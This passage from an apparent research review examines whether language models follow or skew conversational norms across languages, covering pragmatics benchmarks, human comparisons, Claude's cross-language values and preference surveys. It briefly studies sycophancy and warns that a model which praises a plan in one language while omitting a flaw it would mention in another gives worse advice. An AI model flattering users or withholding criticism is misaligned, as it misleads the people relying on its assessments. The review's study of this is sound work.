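The preference switched in 43% of the items on indirect refusals. Braun attributes this to the test, in which the indirect refusals are longer than the direct ones and the paired scenarios differ in more than politeness. The 43% is also inconsistent with the reported accuracies, in which the model favoured the correct refusal in 0% of items under one scenario and 2% under the other. If the correct refusal is the same in both scenarios, the model's preference could hardly ever have switched. If it changes with the scenario, the preference must have switched nearly every time. The accuracies may date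 from before Braun corrected for length.

Braun wrote the items, and independent native speakers have not yet annotated them. J-PragEval is a promising design, but without those annotations it doesn't yet show how far any model departs from Japanese norms. Its results for such a small model are also weak evidence about the assistants most people use.

### Newer models: recognising a hint and answering it

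Two tests from late 2026 include models from that year. Cao, Korhonen and Liu (2026), in *PILAPS*, tested whether models understand what people mean in English and Mandarin. One part has 20 indirect remarks per language, such as a comment that the kitchen is a bit warm, which may be a request to open a window. The Chinese version adapts names, places and idioms instead of translating them literally. The table shows how often models picked the intended meaning from four options.

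| Model | Year | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2026 | 96.7% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 2026 | 93.3% | 98.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2024 | 95.0% | 83.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2024 | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2024 | 88.3% | 36.7% |

Two of the three older Llama models understood indirect English much better than indirect Mandarin. Neither 2026 model shows that weakness, but a 20-item test can't distinguish very good models from one another. A larger set of 718 indirect answers to questions was harder. The models had to decide whether the speaker meant yes or no. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 86% in English and 89% in Mandarin, and DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 66% and 77%. Guessing would score 50%.

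Success in Mandarin may not carry over to languages with less training text. *Read the Room, Read the Image* (2026) pairs indirect requests with pictures and reports that models often mistook Korean requests for plain remarks because they missed the cultural conventions behind them. Such errors were relatively rare in English.

A model that understands a hint must also respond to it appropriately. *APRiL* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested both skills in 2,196 Chinese scenes by having models either analyse a scene or write a reply to it. In one, a professor has not answered an applicant's message for a long time. The silence may be an indirect rejection, so a model that attributes it to a busy schedule might advise the applicant to keep writing, which would put pressure on the professor. Native Chinese speakers reviewed the scenes, annotators checked the scoring rubric for each one,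 and GPT-5.6 Luna, an LLM judge, applied the rubrics.

Across 12 models from 2025 and 2026, the average score was 68 out of 100 for analysis and 27 for replies. Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote the best replies, scoring 43, but its analyses scored 74. Part of the gap between analysis and reply scores comes from the scoring method. Both rubrics deduct points for mistakes, but the reply rubric has 0.82 possible deductions for every available point, compared with 0.45 in the analysis rubric. Without deductions, the averages are 73% for analysis and 50% for replies, and the gap shrinks from 41 points to 23. The remaining gap fits the pattern in the Persian and measurement tests, where models knew more than they used, but its exact size is uncertain because the two rubrics reward different things.

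Native speakers can also judge replies without an answer key. In *PragAlign*, Zhong and Hachisuka (2026) had nine Chinese speakers and three Japanese speakers rank three replies to each of ten situations, with matched versions in each language. One reply in each set came from a model with no special guidance. The Chinese speakers ranked that reply last 47% of the time, while the Japanese speakers ranked it last only 17% of the time and gave it the best average rank. With only three Japanese raters, the differences in that group's rankings could easily be chance. If they held up in a larger sample, they would be a reason not to assume that East Asian users all have the same complaint.

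Models also have to refuse requests themselves. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classified how 16 models turn down harmful requests. The refusals were mostly explicit and moralising, and the models softened them mainly by offering a safer alternative, not by attending to the user's face. These refusals seem far from the vague, rank-sensitive ones that Beebe's Japanese respondents wrote, but the comparison is unfair because developers have good reason to make a refusal to help with a crime unmistakable. We can infer little from them about how the same models would turn down a manager's dinner invitation for a user in Osaka.

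Most of these tests end after one reply, and *VakyArth* (2026), which covers four Indic languages, consists of single utterances and short passages. They therefore leave out what follows the first reply, which is the hardest part of many rituals. An Iranian employee who declines the boss's coffee should usually accept after the boss insists. A model that has learned only to decline would pass this scene in TaarofBench but would keep refusing after the boss insisted.

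## Comparing what models write with what people say

An answer key can show that a reply breaks a community's norms, but not whose norms it follows instead. To find that out, researchers need to know what people write in the same situation. Some have given people and models the same task and compared their responses. Others have compared a model's replies in different languages to see how much its manner depends on the language.

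### Praise and criticism in English

Zhao and Hawkins used scenes in which someone comments on another person's performance, such as a presentation or a piano piece. Each scene states the speaker's true opinion, rated from zero to three hearts, and whether the speaker wants to be informative, kind or both. One version leaves out the speaker's goal.

In the first experiment, models chose from eight answers, which combined "was" or "wasn't" with "terrible", "bad", "good" or "amazing". The larger models' choices mostly resembled those people had made in an earlier study, with a correlation of 0.75 for GPT-4o, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet's was only 0.41. The correlation for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 was under 0.2. When the performance deserved no hearts and the speaker wanted to be both honest and kind, people and the best-fitting open model preferred "wasn't terrible" to "was bad". But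 models sometimes still chose softer wording when the speaker's only goal was to inform, while people often chose "was bad".

In the second experiment, which did not use the list, 156 people from the United States and Britain each wrote replies to four scenes. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B wrote short replies to the same scenes. Two other language models labelled the politeness strategies in every reply, and the researchers checked and corrected the labels.

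People and models both used more positive politeness as the performance got better. People dropped most of their hedging when they had liked what they saw, while the models kept much more of theirs. Zhao and Hawkins ask whether a user should read "your analysis seems reasonably sound" as a hint that something is wrong or as the system's way of expressing full approval. The overall difference in strategies between people and models was small, at 0.023 on a measure that is 0 for identical distributions and can't exceed 1, but it was concentrated in the scenes where there was the least criticism to soften.

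When another 156 English-speaking raters saw a human reply next to a model's, they preferred the model's 66% of the time. The preference was strongest when the goal was to inform (72%) and weakest when the scene gave no goal (58%). A classifier used to separate preferred replies from rejected ones was right 54% of the time, barely better than chance, so it's unclear what the raters liked. They were also onlookers, and someone who had given the presentation might react differently to hedged praise.

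This experiment matters to the question of skew because the models differed from English speakers too. They padded their praise more than the people in the study, who wrote 85% of their replies in the United States, so a German who finds a model's praise padded may be wrong to blame American manners. The habit could still come from English, if models learned the caution that Wierzbicka described in English requests and extended it to compliments. It could equally come from post-training that rewards harmless replies. Without German replies to the same scenes, nobody can say whether the padding is an Anglophone skew.

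There is also no single English baseline. The British and American participants used different strategies, although the small number of British replies (92 of 624 human replies) may have inflated the difference.

### Requests and refusals in English

Models look more like English speakers when they write requests and refusals. *A feasibility study for the application of AI-generated conversations in pragmatic analysis* (Chen, Li and Ye, 2024) used 74 scenes from four decades of speech act research. ChatGPT wrote two short conversations for each, 148 in all, and students at a British university wrote 82. The researchers coded requests with Blum-Kulka and Olshtain's scheme and refusals with Beebe's.

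ChatGPT's requests were almost the same as the students'. The share of strategies that were "Could you" and similar questions differed by less than one percentage point. Refusals differed more. Both groups mostly gave reasons, but ChatGPT expressed more gratitude and empathy, and the students more regret. "Sorry" appeared 108 times per 100 student refusal conversations and 42 times per 100 of ChatGPT's, which also used "I apologize" 27 times. "I understand" appeared an average of once per conversation in ChatGPT's refusals but wasn't among the students' common expressions.

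The refusal figures come from only about a dozen student conversations, and four of ChatGPT's conversations supplied 10 of its 17 expressions of gratitude. The prompts also told both groups how the characters felt (for instance, "as if you feel apologetic"), which may have pushed them towards the same wording. Students rated the conversations on six qualities, including politeness and directness. The only clear difference was in formality, where they found ChatGPT's level more suitable than their fellow students'.

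Raters in Chen and colleagues' study seem to have noticed some difference between the student conversations and ChatGPT's, though they were often wrong. They labelled 81% of the student conversations as human, but only 50% of ChatGPT's. If they had been unable to tell the difference, they would have called both kinds human equally often. Chen and colleagues nevertheless conclude that people couldn't tell the two apart, because raters identified ChatGPT's work only half the time.

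These results are compatible with the feedback experiment. English speakers already hedge, explain and apologise when they request or refuse something, so a model's cautious wording resembles theirs. Praise needs less softening, so the same caution is more noticeable there. A test made up only of requests would therefore make a model seem more like an English speaker than it is.

### Honorifics in Hindi and Bengali

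Honorifics in Hindi and Bengali mark respect even for someone who is only being talked about. In Hindi, "She is a doctor" is *ve chikitsak hain* with respect and *vaha chikitsak hai* without it. *Women, Infamous, and Exotic Beings* (Mukherjee, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) examined 10,000 Hindi and 10,000 Bengali Wikipedia articles about people, gods, animals and fictional characters. Honorific forms appeared in 86.6% of the Bengali articles and 77.9% of the Hindi ones.

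The researchers then had six models, including GPT-4o and the Indian model Krutrim-2, write short paragraphs about subjects with the same mix of characteristics. In some tasks the models wrote directly in Hindi or Bengali, and in others they wrote in English and then translated their own text. They often used fewer honorifics in Hindi than Wikipedia does, particularly when translating. GPT-4o used them in 56.1% of its translations about named subjects. The paper swaps Wikipedia's Hindi and Bengali percentages in this comparison, but GPT-4o's rate is more than 20 points below both. The swap casts more doubt on the finding that most models overuse honorifics in Bengali, because the correct Bengali baseline is almost nine points higher than the one the paper used.

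Translating from English could plausibly lose distinctions of respect. An English draft uses "she" for both a goddess and a schoolgirl, so the model has to decide how much respect to show each when it translates into Hindi. A model writing directly in Hindi also has to decide, but it can draw on Hindi patterns from the start.

Matching Wikipedia wouldn't necessarily be an improvement, though. Hindi articles about men used honorifics about 82% of the time, and those about women 68%. In Bengali the figures were 88% and 85%. Bengali Wikipedia uses honorifics for Malala Yousafzai, who won the Nobel Peace Prize, but Hindi Wikipedia does not. Native speakers whom Mukherjee and colleagues consulted also disagreed about which form to use for the same subject. People's writing is evidence of a norm, but it also contains prejudices that many members of the community would reject.

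### English and Chinese prompts

Studies that change the prompt language can help distinguish between two accounts of how models converse. In the first, a model uses the same Anglophone manner in every language, so its Korean replies follow American norms. Its replies to the same scene should then be much alike across languages and close to what English speakers would say. In the second, a model's manner changes with the language but still doesn't match local norms. Its replies should then differ across languages, and may err in different directions.

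Lu, Song and Zhang (2025), in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, found large differences between models' answers in English and Chinese. They gave GPT-4 and ERNIE 3.5, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, psychological questionnaires and tasks, running each 100 times per language. When asked to choose a pair of circles to represent how close a person is to relatives or colleagues, both models chose circles with more overlap in Chinese. They were also more likely in Chinese to explain someone's behaviour by the situation rather than by personality. Asked to choose an insurance slogan, GPT leaned towards "Your family's future, your promise" in Chinese and "Your future, your peace of mind" in English, according to MIT Sloan's *Generative AI’s hidden cultural tendencies* (2025).

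Most of these measures concern what a model answers, but one concerns how firmly it commits to an answer, which is at least related to directness. Dolan (2026) reports in *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently* that Chinese prompts produced more replies that said the answer depends on the situation, and more that gave a range instead of one score. This doesn't show that the Chinese replies sounded right to Chinese readers, because the comparison is between a model's own replies.

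In a part of the work they call exploratory, Lu and colleagues also added "You are an average person born and living in China" to the English prompts. The English answers then moved towards those that Chinese prompts had produced, so the models could draw on these patterns in English but didn't do so by default. Such a prompt doesn't necessarily make a model answer as people in China do. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) compared eight models' answers about values with real survey data. None of them, including the two Chinese models, aligned strongly with China, even when told to answer as someone from there.

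The difference between languages may not hold for other models. Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, tested eight newer models, including later versions of GPT and ERNIE, and found that the prompt language had little overall effect. They object that Lu's team used only 4 to 12 items per task, while their own main experiments each used 30 to 60. Running a four-item test 100 times shows precisely how a model answers those items, but not whether it would answer others the same way. On the circle task, the only one for which Sun and Wang had the original material, ERNIE still answered differently depending on the language, but the other models did not.

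Their replication may have removed the difference they were looking for in the experiment on explaining behaviour, because they told the models in both languages to answer as an average Chinese person. Lu's team had found that this kind of instruction makes English answers resemble Chinese ones. They also had to write most of their own items and asked the models to justify each answer. The safest reading is that two older models changed their answers with the language on certain tasks, which may not be true of newer models.

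A change in a model's responses with the language of the prompt isn't necessarily a fault, because people also adjust to the language they are using. *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses* cites research in which Chinese-English bilinguals expressed more positive attitudes to mental health issues when they read the same scenario in English rather than Chinese.

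### What models advise and how they say it

*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) separated the effect of prompt language from that of the user's stated country. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave advice on ten dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage or to leave a degree course one's parents had paid for. The prompts were in English or the main language of one of ten countries, with or without a sentence such as "I am from India." Two LLM judges scored the advice from 1 (strongly collectivist, putting family and community first) to 5 (strongly individualist).

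The average was 4.23 when the prompt was in English and named no country. The table shows the averages for the other conditions, each based on 30 replies.

| Country | Local language, no country named | Local language, country named | English, country named |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 3.15 | 2.93 | 3.05 |
| Japan | 3.90 | 3.63 | 3.50 |
| China | 3.95 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| South Korea | 3.98 | 3.87 | 3.77 |
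| Russia | 4.02 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Mexico | 4.05 | 3.52 | 3.50 |
| Brazil | 4.10 | 4.27 | 4.02 |
| Germany | 4.10 | 4.15 | 4.40 |
| Nigeria (English) | 4.17 | 3.77 | 3.78 |

Changing only the language made little difference, except in Hindi. Average scores in every other language stayed within about a third of a point of the English baseline. Nigeria's prompts in the first column were the same English prompts as the baseline, so its 0.06-point difference gives a sense of the noise. Naming the country in English usually had a larger effect than switching language. When the country was already named, switching to the local language made Claude's advice slightly more collectivist and Gemini's slightly more individualist, by about 0.14 points each.

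Jeripity Venkata also compared the advice with each country's answers in the World Values Survey and found the advice more individualist by 0.76 points on average. The gap was 1.85 for Nigeria and 0.82 for India, while for Japan the advice was 0.43 points more collectivist than the survey. The sizes of these gaps are doubtful because the survey scores put Japan at exactly 5.00 on divorce and Nigeria at exactly 1.00. The paper explains these scores as the ends of the survey's answer scale, but a national average can only reach the end of a scale if every respondent gives the same extreme answer, so the conversion must have stretched the differences between countries. Some topics are also loosely matched, such as advice on arranged marriage with attitudes to divorce.

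If the scores are taken at face value, the models' advice to American users was more individualist than Americans themselves are. The paper's survey scores for the United States average 3.58 over the ten dilemmas, about 0.65 points less individualist than the advice. This gap is only a little smaller than the one for India. Models seem to exaggerate individualism in their advice as they exaggerate hedging in their praise, although the evidence on advice is much weaker because no people wrote advice for comparison.

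The scores measure whether advice is individualist or collectivist, not how polite it is. A reply in deferential Hindi, full of respect for a woman's in-laws, would score as individualist if it told her to keep her career, while a blunt reply telling her to give it up would score as collectivist. But Jeripity Venkata notes that formal Hindi is more deferential than casual English, so a judge might mistake a respectful tone for collectivist advice. Replies to English prompts that named India scored just as low, which is evidence against tone being the main explanation. Still, the non-English prompts were machine-translated, and no native speakers checked the judges' scores.

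In one dilemma that involves a conversational norm, the user is sure that a manager is wrong but works in a place where open objections seem disrespectful. The models tended to advise caution and were slightly more deferential than the survey scores predicted. A model can therefore recommend personal choice in marriage without recommending frankness at work, so researchers can't infer its advice on directness from a general score for individualism.

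### Agreeing and disagreeing

Open disagreement risks a loss of face in many communities, so one might expect a model that adapts to local norms to disagree more readily in some languages than others. Aldahlawi, Rahman and Ahmad (2026), in *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs*, gave three small models from 2024 the same 353 opinions in six languages. The opinions came from tweets about climate change, abortion, feminism and atheism. The table shows how often each model agreed.

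| Model | Arabic | Chinese | English | French | Portuguese | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 45% | 18% | 18% | 18% | 10% | 25% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 21% | 8% | 3% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 36% | 43% | 11% | 43% | 2% | 35% |

The language clearly matters, but the differences are hard to attribute to local manners. Gemini agreed with 35% of the opinions in Spanish and 2% of the same opinions in Portuguese. This gap seems more likely to come from a small difference in how the translated question reads, or in how each language's training data treat these topics, than from Spanish speakers being more agreeable than Portuguese speakers. Claude agreed more often in Arabic than in English, but this doesn't show a tendency to please users, because it also disagreed more often (27% against 4%) and was neutral less often.

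The test is also a poor measure of sycophancy, which means agreeing with users to please them. The prompt attributes each opinion to "one of my friends" and doesn't say whether the user shares it, so agreeing with the opinion might please the user or annoy them. To detect sycophancy, researchers would have to vary the user's stated view and check whether the model's answer changed to match.

The user's tone also affects a model's replies. Mehta, Saxena and colleagues (*No Universal Courtesy*, 2026) sent polite and rude prompts to five models and scored the replies for qualities such as clarity and depth. Courteous or direct prompts worked best in English, deferential and indirect ones in Hindi, and assertive ones in Spanish. The scores give little indication of whether the replies themselves were polite.

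### Does one manner carry over into every language?

The single-manner account fits the evidence on content and meaning better than the evidence on politeness. Advice changed little between most languages, and Gemini 2.5 Pro interpreted "this" and "that" in Chinese much as English speakers do in English. But the account can't explain why models followed taarof better in Persian or why most were too formal in Bangla.

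The shifting-manner account fits both results, since even in Persian the models fell short of native speakers. But it is too easy to satisfy, because almost any difference between languages counts in its favour. Gemini's Spanish and Portuguese answers differed enormously without coming any closer to a known norm in either language. The account explains something only if the shift is towards what speakers of the language do, as it was in the Persian result but not in the results on agreement.

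Both accounts also leave out the possibility that part of a model's manner belongs to no community. In *Not What, But How*, Pawar, Masud and colleagues (2026) gave three small open models 376,000 questions from Reddit forums about seven countries and had LLM judges label how the replies were framed. Ministral was the most likely to write as if it belonged to the community and to generalise about groups. Llama was the most restrained. These rankings held across the countries and topics the researchers examined. Nearly all the replies were in English, so the study shows that a model's style persists across subjects, but not whether it persists across languages. Still, all three models were trained largely on English text, so the English alone can't easily explain why their styles differ.

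On current evidence, the shifting-manner account describes models' politeness better than the single-manner account does, though models also mix in an assistant style of their own. The evidence is thin because the studies that compare models' free writing with people's are in English, and most studies that vary the language have no human replies for comparison. A stronger test would have Koreans and Americans reply to the same scenes in their own languages, and have a model reply in both. If Korean readers found the model's Korean replies closer to translations of the American replies than to other Koreans' replies, the single-manner account would have the support it now lacks.

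## Records of real conversations and surveys of users

In most tests so far, researchers wrote the scenarios. Records of real conversations show how a model treats people who ask their own questions, and surveys show how people would like it to behave. This evidence is limited because companies keep their users' conversations private and few surveys ask about tone.

### Claude in 20 languages

Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (July 2026) draws on 309,815 Claude.ai conversations in which users gave Claude subjective tasks, such as advising on whether to take a new job. The sample was split evenly across three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and the site's 20 most common languages, with roughly 5,000 conversations for each combination of model and language. The conversations took place over two weeks in May 2026, according to The Decoder's *Claude responds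 with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*.

To describe Claude's replies, the researchers started with 3,307 "values" that Huang, Durmus and colleagues had identified in conversations from February 2025 for *Values in the Wild*. A value here is any consideration about what is good or proper that seems to have shaped a reply, such as encouragement or accuracy. The researchers merged the list into 339 broader values and had Claude mark each one as present or absent in every conversation. They then looked for values that tend to appear together and summarised the patterns as four axes.

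| Axis | Typical values at each end | Languages that stand out |
|---|---|---|
| Deference or caution | Accommodation; harm reduction | Most deference in Arabic, most caution in English |
| Warmth or rigour | Encouragement; accuracy | Most warmth in Hindi and Arabic, most rigour in English and Russian |
| Depth or brevity | Nuance; doing only what the user asked | Depth in English, brevity in Arabic |
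| Candour or execution | Intellectual humility; focus on results | Candour in Dutch, execution in Indonesian |

Each label moves a conversation towards one end of an axis. In Hindi and Arabic, Claude expressed warmth through polite language, humour and praise for the user's ideas and work. In English and Russian, it more often challenged assumptions, corrected details and asked for evidence. The languages differed most on this axis and on the one from candour to execution.

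People may also ask for different things in different languages. If Hindi speakers wanted more wedding speeches and Russian speakers more code reviews, the Hindi replies would be warmer for that reason alone. Anthropic therefore controlled statistically for the task, the topic and the values that users expressed. The four axes capture 15% of the remaining variation. They would capture only about 1% if the 339 labels varied equally and independently, so the values do cluster, but the axes still miss most of the differences between conversations.

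The differences between models are small compared with the variation between conversations. On average, Sonnet 4.6 was 0.17 standard deviations towards warmth and Opus 4.6 was 0.10 towards rigour, a gap of 0.27. If conversations followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen Sonnet 4.6 conversation would be warmer than a randomly chosen Opus 4.6 one about 58% of the time. The article's text names the languages at the extremes of each axis but doesn't give the size of the differences between them. With about 15,500 conversations per language, a gap of 0.03 standard deviations would usually count as statistically significant, so a difference can be reliable but too small for a user to notice.

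### What could explain the differences

These results fit the shifting-manner account better than the single-manner one, and they come from newer models than most of the earlier evidence. Claude's manner in English stands out from its manner in other languages on three of the four axes.

*One Model, Many Personalities*, hilaryan's commentary on what the study means for multilingual products, argues that the controls rule out the explanation that people ask for different things in different languages. That is fair about what people ask for, but the controls may not capture how they ask. Sonnet 4.6 tends to mirror the user's tone and formality, so someone who opens with a long, courteous greeting may get a warmer answer in any language. The control for users' values would miss much of this if the labels were as sparse as in the 2025 study, where Claude noted a user's value only when the user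 stated it and found none in 54.9% of conversations.

The labeller was Sonnet 4.6, one of the three models under study, and it might mistake ordinary courtesy for warmth in some languages. For example, it could count a respectful verb ending in Hindi as politeness, while an equally respectful English sentence has no such ending. Anthropic reviewed labels by hand and tested the method on 800 conversations translated into eight languages. The Decoder reports that the company still does not rule out some bias. The translation test can't show whether bias remains because translation changes how polite a message sounds, as it did with the Wikipedia editor's request to please stop editing.

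The axes also don't distinguish more praise from fewer corrections, and either or both could move replies in Hindi closer to warmth. The difference matters to users because extra praise changes the tone of the feedback, while missing corrections make it less useful.

The study also doesn't compare Claude with people, so it can't measure skew. Researchers would need to know how Hindi speakers give one another feedback to tell whether Claude's Hindi is warmer than theirs, cooler or about right.

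Anthropic does not know what causes the differences. It suggests that training Claude to express consistent values may work better in languages with more data, and that some languages' data may contain a larger share of professional writing. Outsiders can't easily check either suggestion, though their access may be improving. Anthropic's appendix to *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot with research groups from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

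### What people ask for and what they choose

Some users tell a model how they want it to talk. Huang and colleagues found that directness was among the ten values users stated most often, although it came up in only 1.5% of the conversations they examined. Surveys that record people's backgrounds can show whether such wishes differ between communities.

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, including samples matched to the census in Britain and the United States. Participants first rated the importance of various qualities in a language model from 0 to 100. They then held about six conversations each, in which up to four of 21 models answered the opening message and the participant scored every reply. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89 in importance. Reflecting the participant's own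 values averaged only 54, and ratings varied widely.

The scores also give some evidence about tone. Replies scored higher when they ended with a question such as "Would you like to know more?" and lower when they contained phrases like "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions". Refusals lowered scores further. Together with formatting and length, these features explained only 6% of the variation in scores.

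Model preferences differed by region. A small Mistral model ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than it did overall, and a small Llama model ranked seven places lower among those in Asia. These shifts are weak evidence of regional tastes in manners, because the models differed in much more than tone and rankings based on 100 people were very noisy.

Kirk and colleagues also found that what people said they valued in the survey was only weakly related to the reasons they later gave for choosing a reply. Surveys that ask people to imagine their ideal assistant may therefore be a poor guide to what they value in actual replies. PRISM includes only English speakers, so it can't show what people want from a model in Hindi or Arabic. *PLURAL* (2026), which introduces another preference dataset, criticises PRISM for leaning heavily towards Western countries.

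A smaller survey found large differences in the relationship people want with AI. Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI*, analysed answers from 127 European Americans, 105 African Americans and 116 Chinese people. Each participant read about an imaginary future system, such as one that manages a home or supports learning, and described the ideal version. The table shows the average importance of control and connection on a five-point scale, and the share of each group that chose certain descriptions over their opposites.

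| | European Americans | African Americans | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of control over the AI | 4.21 | 4.08 | 3.72 |
| Importance of connection with it | 2.61 | 3.13 | 3.81 |
| "Maintains a personal connection", not an impersonal algorithm | 21% | 36% | 66% |
| Has feelings and emotions | 24% | 44% | 82% |
| Behaves differently across situations, not consistently | 33% | 40% | 89% |

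The last row is the most relevant to conversational norms. Two-thirds of the European Americans wanted an AI that behaves the same everywhere, while almost nine in ten of the Chinese respondents wanted one that adapts to the situation. Adapting to the situation doesn't necessarily mean adapting to the user's nationality, and the question didn't mention speech. The Chinese respondents, recruited in Beijing, were also younger, more often male and higher on the income scale than the Americans. The group differences in control, connection and overall preference for a more active AI remained after the researchers adjusted for these factors, but the samples are too small and unusual to represent whole countries.

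### Variation within countries

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) used much larger samples. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants read everyday requests in a language of their country and chose among four replies. One was a default reply from Llama 3.3. The researchers had selected the other three so that two expressed opposite values and the third was a balance between them.

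To show why this matters, they describe a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, while others would prefer secular comfort. Offering condolences is a speech act, so the example comes close to describing a conversational norm, but the survey measured values such as religious tradition and personal autonomy, not politeness.

In all five countries, people's average choices clustered around the balanced reply, but many people leaned clearly in each direction. The 21 models that Zhang and colleagues tested were far more alike than the people were. Their English replies leaned almost entirely towards secular and self-expressive values, and fitted only 41% of people's preference scores. This lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models gave more traditional replies in Hindi.

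The researchers, most of them at Meta, then built Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons made by 3,603 people in the same five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. The researchers also changed how the candidate replies are produced, because raters can choose only from the replies they see. When a model wrote four replies independently, they included a traditional one 15% of the time on average. When the researchers asked the model to write all four together, with diverse values, the figure rose to 60%.

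The same problem would affect preference data on manners. If every candidate reply accepts the boss's offer of coffee, an Iranian rater cannot show that declining would be better. Recruiting more Iranian raters would not help unless the model also generated suitable replies.

Community Alignment can also be used to test whether people prefer a model that agrees with them. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) compared chosen and rejected replies in the English part of the dataset. The chosen reply was more agreeable than the rejected one in 16.5% of comparisons, less agreeable in 15.7%, and equally agreeable in the rest. Results for all languages together were similarly even. However, these raters were paid to compare replies, and people who have just shown a model their own business plan may want agreement more.

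Substance also seems to matter more than courtesy in *Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment* (2025), where reasoning and nuance predicted top scores better than any other quality, including respect. The paper puts the effect at 18% higher odds of a top score when the probability of a reply showing reasoning and nuance rises by ten percentage points. If that probability runs from 0 to 1, the reported coefficient of 1.036 implies a smaller effect:

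exp(0.1 × 1.036) − 1 = 0.11, or 11%

The paper's figure takes a tenth of the effect of going from 0 to 1, which overstates small changes because odds multiply.

### Should a model follow local norms?

Ge and colleagues argue for AI that responds to the cultures of its users. In their view, the usual design, in which people control an impersonal tool, reflects one culture's idea of how a person relates to the world. A similar argument applies to language. A developer who wants the same plain manner everywhere still has to decide whether the model says *apni*, *tumi* or *tui* in Bangla, and which sentence endings it uses in Japanese. Since no choice is neutral, it seems better to choose the form speakers would expect than to accept whatever form happens to result from the training data.

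Others would rather have a consistent, plain assistant. The high ratings for factuality and helpfulness in PRISM give this view some support, as do the answers of European Americans who wanted AI to behave consistently. But the Chinese answers to the same question suggest that the wish for consistency is more common in some communities than others. People who want accurate answers can also be annoyed by the wrong pronoun.

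A more serious objection is that national defaults stereotype individuals. In the survey by Ge and colleagues, 34% of the Chinese respondents preferred an impersonal algorithm, so a model that assumed every Chinese user wanted a personal connection would be wrong about a third of them. The two American samples differed from each other, so treating Americans as one group would also be wrong. Kirk and colleagues found that even the most popular model in their US sample had a 45% chance of being someone's first choice among four. Prompt language is an even rougher guide than nationality, since people speak Arabic in more than twenty countries and many Indians write to models in English.

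This objection applies more to fixed national settings than to adaptation in general. A model needs some default style for a new user, and it can adjust when the user writes casually or asks for blunt comments. The harder problem is that users may not know what they are missing. Someone who gets only encouragement for a plan in Hindi has no reason to suspect that the model would have criticized the same plan in Russian.

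Anthropic uses almost this example. If a Hindi speaker and a Russian speaker each ask Claude to assess the same business plan, they could end up with different ideas of how good it is. Suppose the plan leaves out the cost of rent. If Claude praises the idea in Hindi and then points out the missing rent, it has adapted its wording. If it gives the praise but never mentions the rent, the Hindi speaker has received worse advice, however well the reply fits local manners.

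Developers could therefore let wording vary while requiring the same information in every language. Models already seem to keep some kinds of content stable. When The Argument, an online magazine, asked models about social values in six languages, they mostly gave the same secular, liberal answers. But changing the wording can sometimes change the information. Where people criticize by hinting or by saying nothing, following the local norm closely would mean not mentioning the rent and relying on the reader to notice. A reader might infer criticism from a colleague's silence but not from a machine's, because the machine may have left the rent out by mistake. Researchers could test this by asking Hindi and Russian speakers to list the plan's problems after reading the replies, then comparing the lists.

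*Claude's Constitution*, which is Anthropic's final authority on how it wants Claude to behave and is central to Claude's training, calls for qualities such as warmth, caution and honesty. Anthropic acknowledges that the document does not specify how these qualities should vary between languages. The company says that it did not deliberately choose the differences it found and does not yet know how much variation is desirable. It adds that deciding this would mean weighing the views of each language's speakers.

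For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, an AI interviewer spoke with users in 159 countries and 70 languages about their hopes and concerns. Anthropic suggests using the same tool to ask about users' trust in Claude and the quality of their decisions, then comparing the answers with the values Claude expressed.

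## Experiments that trace the skew to a stage of training

Anthropic suspects that uneven data help explain why Claude's manner differs between languages, but it can't confirm this from Claude's conversations. A finished model has only one training history, so its conversations can't show how it would have talked after a different one. *Cross-Lingual Response Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) compares Claude's replies in six languages and reports that only the German reply to someone seeking emotional support gave the number of a crisis line, but this comparison can't establish whether the training data were responsible either.

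To find a cause, researchers have to compare models that were trained differently. They can compare a base model with the assistant made from it to see at which stage a trait appears. They can fine-tune two base models on the same two datasets to see whether the trait depends more on the base model or on the fine-tuning. The most direct test, and the most expensive, is to pretrain otherwise identical models on different text.

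The main experiments of this kind measured errors of judgement, stereotypes and choices of country. None measured politeness, so their results apply to conversational norms only by analogy.

### Swapping the fine-tuning data

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) studies 32 cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from rational judgement. Its test for anchoring, for example, asks a model what share of something to allocate, then asks again after mentioning 74%. The bias score is the difference between the two answers, scaled to run from −1 to 1.

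The experiment used two openly documented base models, OLMo-7B and Google's T5-11B, and two fine-tuning datasets. Tulu-2 consists of dialogues with an assistant, and Flan consists of single questions and answers from over 1,000 language tasks. Training each base model on each dataset three times, with different random seeds, produced 12 models. The analysis treated each model's 32 scores as a point in space. If fine-tuning data determined the biases, models that shared a dataset would lie close together.

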